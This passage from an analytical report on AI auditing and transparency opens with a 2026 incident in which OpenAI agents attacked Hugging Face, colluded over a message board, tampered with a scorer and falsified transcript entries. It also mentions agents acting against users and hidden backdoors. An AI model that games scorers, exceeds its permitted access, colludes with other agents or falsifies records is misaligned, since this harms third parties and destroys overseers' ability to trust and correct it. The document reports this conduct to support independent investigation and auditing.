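| 21 July | OpenAI discloses this publicly |

OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents nine days after the break-in began and a week after it ended. It had records of the activity throughout, and alerts before the attack began. But the managers responsible for detecting incidents did not realise at the time that a message board existed or what it meant. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to a faster response.

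Comparing two companies' records finally established the connection. OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account with an outside service. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own investigation. That investigation had also found the address of OpenAI's internal service and the same outside account.

OpenAI's report describes the attack as an attempt to find or steal solutions, while the investigators' report emphasises the scorer. The investigators' explanation fits the sequence of events better, since the agents already had a way to produce answers. OpenAI also states that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders or monitors use. This is hard to reconcile with the falsified entries in the transcripts it gave the investigators, unless its graders and monitors use a different record.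 Neither report resolves this discrepancy.

Some information appears only in OpenAI's report. OpenAI says it reviewed past training runs and found that cheating had become more common during training. If so, this would explain much of what happened, but outsiders cannot check it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI omitted the exact prompt it gave the agents. The investigators summarise the instructions, which told each agent to use only the specified weakness.

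Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that without voluntary disclosure, no independent institution would have discovered or confirmed what happened. That may be slightly too strong, because Hugging Face had announced the break-in and its records contained an OpenAI address. But Hugging Face probably would not have learned how 1,200 agents had worked together, since OpenAI held that evidence.

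### Recovering evidence when logs are missing

The investigators could estimate missing times because other records had survived. If someone strips the agents' names from a log, or only the final text remains, an auditor may not be able to tell which agent wrote what. Implicit execution tracing, a method that Nian and colleagues discuss, puts some of that information into the text itself.

Each agent gets a secret key, which slightly changes how likely its model is to choose certain words. Readers don't notice the pattern, but anyone with the keys can test each stretch of text to see which agent's key matches best. A change in the best match suggests that one agent handed over to another.

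In a simplified version, each key marks half of all tokens as favoured. Text from a different source should contain about 50% favoured tokens. If a 200-token passage contains 130, the z-score is

z = (130 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) ≈ 4.2

which chance would rarely produce. With the same proportion in a 20-token passage (13 out of 20), z is only 1.3, which is weak evidence. The method therefore suits long reports better than short tool calls, and a later rewrite could weaken the signal.

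In controlled experiments, Nian and colleagues recovered part of the information about responsibility without conventional logs. But the method can't replace those logs. Developers have to install it before anything goes wrong, and the auditor has to trust whoever holds the keys. In the refund case, it might show which agent wrote the message to the customer, but not whether anyone had approved the payment.

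### The access investigators need

METR had published proposals for such investigations in July, shortly before its first visit to OpenAI. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants AI companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the investigations. Two months earlier, it had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

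The August investigation fell well short of the access METR had proposed:

| Access that METR proposes | What the investigators had |
|---|---|
| Run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct incidents | About 1,300 transcripts with small gaps, which OpenAI had selected |
| Interview staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
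| Search the training data for similar incidents | Outside the scope |
| For deeper investigations, remove parts of the training data and measure the effect on behaviour | Outside the scope |

The first item, access to the main model, would make the most difference. Investigators could have changed one condition at a time, such as removing the impossible tasks or the message board, and counted how often the agents still cheated. The auditor in the refund case learned more about the cause from 400 test runs than from the log. Investigators could run such tests under supervision on OpenAI's own machines, so the company wouldn't have to release the model.

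METR accepts that a full investigation could take weeks or months, and suggests publishing basic facts first. Its president described the incident and wider patterns of agent risk to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September (Painter, 2026, *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*).

The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026) reported in September that the state's legislature had passed SB 813, which would require the state to certify independent organisations to test frontier models by January 2028. A certified organisation would still need access to the models and records, either by law or by agreement with the company.

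## What openness does not establish

Outsiders learned about the reasoning OpenAI's agents produced in July 2026 largely because OpenAI let them read the transcripts. Supporters of openness want checks that don't depend on such permission. Published formats, code, weights and logs can provide some of these checks, but people often infer more from openness than it justifies.

### The case for openness

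Anyone can check an open system without asking its supplier. Kuditipudi and colleagues were able to show that a Pythia model was almost certainly mislabelled because its developers had published the training data in order. Khan was able to find faults in agent frameworks because anyone can download and run them. A shared format lets many tools read the same record, so auditors can use their own. Customers can move to another supplier that supports the same interface. When someone finds a fault in shared code, one fix can reach everyone who installs the update.

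Website certificates show how well this can work. In September 2015, Google checked the public logs and found a certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Thawte, a brand of the security company Symantec, had issued it. Symantec said employees had been running tests and reported 23 such certificates. Google then found several more within minutes by checking the logs. When Symantec looked again, it found another 164 certificates for existing domains and 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. In 2017, after an independent researcher found more wrongly issued certificates in the logs, browser makers decided to phase out trust in Symantec's certificates.

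The public logs exposed errors that Symantec's own review had missed. But Google could easily recognise a false certificate because it knew which ones it had requested, and it could punish Symantec because it makes the Chrome browser. A stranger who found two 240-euro payments in a public log wouldn't know whether they belonged to one refund, and couldn't make the shop act.

### From a published format to available records

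A published format helps people read a record only if they can get the record. Of the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues studied, 20 support MCP, but only 10 give users detailed traces of the agent's actions with visible reasoning. Another 12 offer no usage monitoring or only notify users when they reach a limit. ChatGPT Agent is the only one that signs its web requests so that a website can verify their origin, although the standard for such signatures is public.

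The index also has eight safety fields for each of its 30 agents, 240 in total. Its compilers found no public information for 135 of these fields, and nothing about third-party testing for 23 of the agents.

These figures describe what companies had published by the end of 2025. The researchers didn't test the products, and a business customer may get better records under its contract. An outside auditor without such a contract would still have little information to examine.

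The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores the companies that build the models on 100 indicators, such as whether they disclose their data sources and computing power. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) covers 13 companies. The last column of the table comes from the project's website, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Stanford CRFM, 2025).

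| Edition | Average score | Highest score | Contacted companies that agreed to submit a report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 37 | 54 | Not requested |
| 2024 | 58 | 85 | 74% |
| 2025 | 41 | 95 | 30% |

Scores fell in 2025 partly because the researchers added new indicators and raised the standard for several old ones. They also scored some companies for the first time. But some companies published less than before. For example, AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 how much computation and energy it used for training, but did not in 2025.

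Five of the 13 companies release the weights of their flagship models. The published averages imply that these five scored about 50 on transparency, compared with about 35 for the other eight. Much of that lead comes from IBM, which scored 95; without it, the open group would average about 39. DeepSeek scored 32 and Alibaba 26, even though anyone can download their models. Stanford CRFM concludes that openness correlates with transparency but isn't sufficient for it.

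A shared format makes records easier to demand. The shop can require its supplier by contract to export a record of every payment in OpenTelemetry's format, with the arguments included, and can check a sample export before paying the supplier. Without a common format, it would have to negotiate and test a custom export. But the shop gets the records because of the contract, and a small business may have too little bargaining power to get those terms.

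### From published code or weights to known behaviour

Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017) argue in *Accountable Algorithms* that publishing a program's source code is often neither sufficient nor necessary for holding an automated decision to account.

Experts can miss faults in code they are free to read. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in widely used internet security software, passed an open-source review and then went unnoticed for two years. Even the best commercial tools for finding that type of error missed it, because its structure differed slightly from the patterns they checked for.

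Code can also behave differently depending on the data it reads, the versions of other software it uses and even the time of day. Analysts can run the program as well as read it, but can try only some of the possible inputs. And a company could apply a different rule from the one it published.

Rice's theorem also limits what openness can establish. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. This doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs or restricted languages such as Cedar.

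Source code reveals even less about a language model. The training code shows how the model learned, but what it learned is in the weights. If the developer publishes those too, anyone with suitable hardware can calculate how likely the model is to produce each next token. But nobody can tell what the model will do with a 480-euro refund by reading billions of numbers. Auditors have to run the model, and the result also depends on the prompt, the tools, the harness and usually some random choice among likely tokens.

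Testing is good at finding common behaviour. In the refund audit, model v7 split 40 of 200 test refunds, so the auditor could hardly have missed it. But if a model did something harmful in one request out of 1,000, 200 tests would miss it about 82% of the time (0.999²⁰⁰). An auditor would need about 3,000 tests without a failure to conclude with 95% confidence that the rate was below one in 1,000, and the conclusion would apply only to requests like those in the tests. Ordinary tests might never trigger a back door that responds only to a secret phrase.

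Published weights are still very useful. Kroll and colleagues point out that someone who can see a program's internals can run every test available to an outsider, and can also use the internals to choose better tests. Similarly, someone with a model's weights can examine its activations, compare it with a suspected parent, and repeat the tests years later, even if the developer has stopped offering the model. But publishing the weights doesn't ensure that anyone does this, and most downloaded models are probably never examined this way.

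### Proving which rule applied without publishing it

Kroll and colleagues also argue that people can sometimes verify a decision without seeing the code. They aim for "procedural regularity", in which an organisation fixes a rule in advance and applies it consistently to everyone. One of their tools is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope, fixing the rule while keeping it hidden.

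Suppose the shop wants to keep its refund rule secret. It can choose a long random number k and publish

c = H(rule || k)

where H and || have the same meaning as in the hash chain. The value c doesn't reveal the rule. If a dispute arises later, the shop gives the auditor the rule and k, and the auditor recomputes c. If the shop substituted the later revision r41 for r40, the result wouldn't match.

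This proves which rule the shop had fixed, but not that the shop used it. Kroll and colleagues therefore add zero-knowledge proofs, which can show that a statement is true without revealing the secret behind it. The shop could prove that each decision followed from the committed rule and the recorded inputs while keeping the limit secret. These proofs can be inefficient in some applications, but a refund limit should be a fairly easy case because it requires only an addition and a comparison. Proving every calculation inside a large language model would be much harder.

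The split refund would pass this check, because the engine applied r40 correctly to both payments. Kroll and colleagues acknowledge that procedural regularity doesn't make a rule good. The proof also wouldn't show that r40 differed from the finance team's written policy.

### From visibility to understanding

Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* challenges the assumption, made in many calls for transparency, that people who can see inside a system will understand it and can then govern it. The paper lists ten limitations of transparency. An organisation can bury an important document among thousands of irrelevant ones, by accident or on purpose. Disclosure also leaves individuals to interpret what they find, and it may change nothing if the organisation can withstand the embarrassment.

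Ananny and Crawford recommend examining the whole system, including its people and institutions, instead of only the code. This is good advice for an auditor, but their argument is conceptual, so it doesn't measure how often visibility fails to help. Several experiments have tested this more directly.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with the help of a simple formula. Everyone received the same predictions, but only some could see how the formula worked, such as how much it added for each bathroom. People who saw a simple version of the formula became better at guessing its predictions, but not at following it when that would have helped them.

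The formula gave far too high a price for an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. The same happened in a second experiment with different prices. The extra detail probably distracted people from the odd layout. In the fourth experiment, the difference essentially disappeared when a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual.

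That formula had at most eight factors, while an agent's trace can include hundreds of steps. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check an agent that uses a web browser. In their first study, one participant believed a log entry saying the agent had added three items to a shopping cart, although the browser showed that it had added only two.

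The researchers then designed a new display that spelled out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with 12 people. They measured its effects in standard deviations:

- People found errors faster, by 0.65.
- Their accuracy improved by only 0.18, which the researchers don't consider meaningful.
- When they missed an error, their confidence that the agent was right was higher by 0.85.

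The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate improvement in accuracy. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying, although it comes from the same small sample. Across the studies, people who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process looked reasonable.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people work on programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent produced correct code, defective code that passed the available checks, or code that visibly failed. Participants readily noticed the visible failures, but they often missed the defects that passed the checks, while feeling highly confident. Some ran only general checks, and others misinterpreted evidence of the defect. The split refund was the same kind of defect, since both payments succeeded and nothing raised an error.

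Everyone in this experiment had access to the agent's work, so the experiment shows that access wasn't enough, but not whether it helped. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) similarly found that people who missed an error in a model's written reasoning trusted the model nearly as much as people whose version contained no error.

In a more encouraging experiment by Hossain and colleagues, people approved fewer unsafe requests when the interface showed them more facts. The kind of information may explain why the results differ. Their interface included the user's original instructions, which reviewers could compare with the agent's request. A list of price factors included nothing similar to help people notice that three bathrooms were too many for one bedroom.

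Auditors also work differently from most people who use agents. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites interviews with 17 developers who oversee agents mainly through spot checks and rules of thumb. An auditor can take weeks and use software to search every run. A search for orders refunded above the limit without approval would find the split refund even if nobody had noticed anything odd. The experiments therefore give little reason to deny auditors complete records, though they are a strong argument against a company's claim that its users oversee an agent because they can open its trace.

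### From "open" to independent

Widder, Whittaker and West argue in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024) that a shop that uses an open model may still depend on a large AI company. They accept that open AI can let people inspect, reuse and extend a model. But building and running one takes data, human labour, software frameworks and a great deal of computing power, and a few large companies control much of this. They conclude that openness alone doesn't reduce the concentration of power in AI.

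A company can benefit from an open standard without charging for it. Meta created PyTorch and Google created TensorFlow, two of the main frameworks for building models. Both are free to use, and because they are popular, many engineers learn to work in ways that suit those companies' own systems.

Nearly all the agents that Staufer and colleagues studied similarly depend on the GPT, Claude or Gemini families of models. Nine let customers choose between model providers, which makes it easier to leave one. But a price rise, an outage or a safety fault at a single provider can affect many products from different companies. Support for MCP doesn't prevent this, and suppliers often promote their own connectors over open MCP servers.

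The concentration helps auditors by letting them focus their tests on a handful of models. But it also gives providers more influence over auditors, who may need permission, data and computing credits from them, as the investigators of the July 2026 attack did.

Cursor built Composer 2 on Kimi's open weights, which gave it a capable model without renting one from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. However, it also did a great deal of further training, which few companies could afford.

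A small shop can still benefit from running an open model unchanged, because it can keep an exact copy, move that copy to another hosting company and prevent anyone from silently updating it. This would solve one of the worst problems in the refund audit, which is finding out whether the model has changed, but the shop would still depend on chip makers and the model's original developer.

### What disclosure costs

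Logs contain personal information. If the shop published the full refund trace, anyone could learn what the customer had bought and why they returned it.

Companies also have trade secrets. Kroll and colleagues give the example of a lender's formula for assessing borrowers, which competitors could copy. This is a reasonable argument for keeping some rules and weights out of public view, but a poor one for refusing to show a customer the record of their own refund, because that record reveals very little about how the shop's software works.

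Publication can also help people get around a rule. Kroll and colleagues note that if a tax authority published the signs of fraud it looks for, people who cheat could avoid those signs, making them less useful. In the refund case, a published limit of 300 euros invites dishonest claims for 299 euros, or requests for two payments of 240. Keeping the limit from customers wouldn't have prevented the split in this case, though, because the agent had the limit in its prompt.

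The better defence is a rule that still works when people know it. Kroll and colleagues observe that people are more likely to manipulate a measure if it is easy to change. A customer can easily change the size of a refund request, but to get around a limit on the total refunded for an order, they would have to place separate orders from the start. The shop can therefore publish a limit on the total with less risk than a limit on each refund.

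Random reviews of whole orders help too, because the shop can announce them without saying which orders it will check.

Secrecy also keeps customers from learning which rule the shop applied. Without knowing that, they can't effectively challenge a refusal, and they may reasonably suspect that an employee made the rule up.

### Different access for different people

Most of these costs come from giving everyone the same access. With tiered access, the shop would instead give people different records according to their role:

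| Who | What they can see or do |
|---|---|
| Everyone | The refund policy, the log's schema, the dates of model changes, and commitments to the detailed rules and logs |
| The customer | The records of their own order, the rule that applied and any approval |
| An independent auditor | Complete traces and past rules, samples that the auditor draws, and test runs on each model version |
| A regulator or court | The same, with the legal power to demand more |

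An auditor can then read customers' messages under a duty of confidentiality, and a supplier can let the auditor test a secret model on the supplier's own machines. This answers most objections based on privacy and trade secrets. It also gives the auditor more useful evidence than a public release of the weights, because the auditor can study the model with the shop's actual prompt and tools.

The main objection is that everyone else has to trust the auditor. A company could choose a friendly one, withhold inconvenient records or remove important findings from the report. To make that harder, someone other than the audited company should appoint the auditor, and the auditor should publish the scope of the work and describe anything the company removed. Public commitments would also help, because two auditors could each confirm that they had received the same rules and logs, and that the company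 had committed to them before the dispute.

Tiered access also gives up part of what made the certificate logs effective. Nobody had appointed the researcher who found Symantec's later errors, and that person might never have had access under a system limited to approved auditors. The shop should therefore publish whatever it can without exposing its customers or making fraud easier, even if it already has an auditor.
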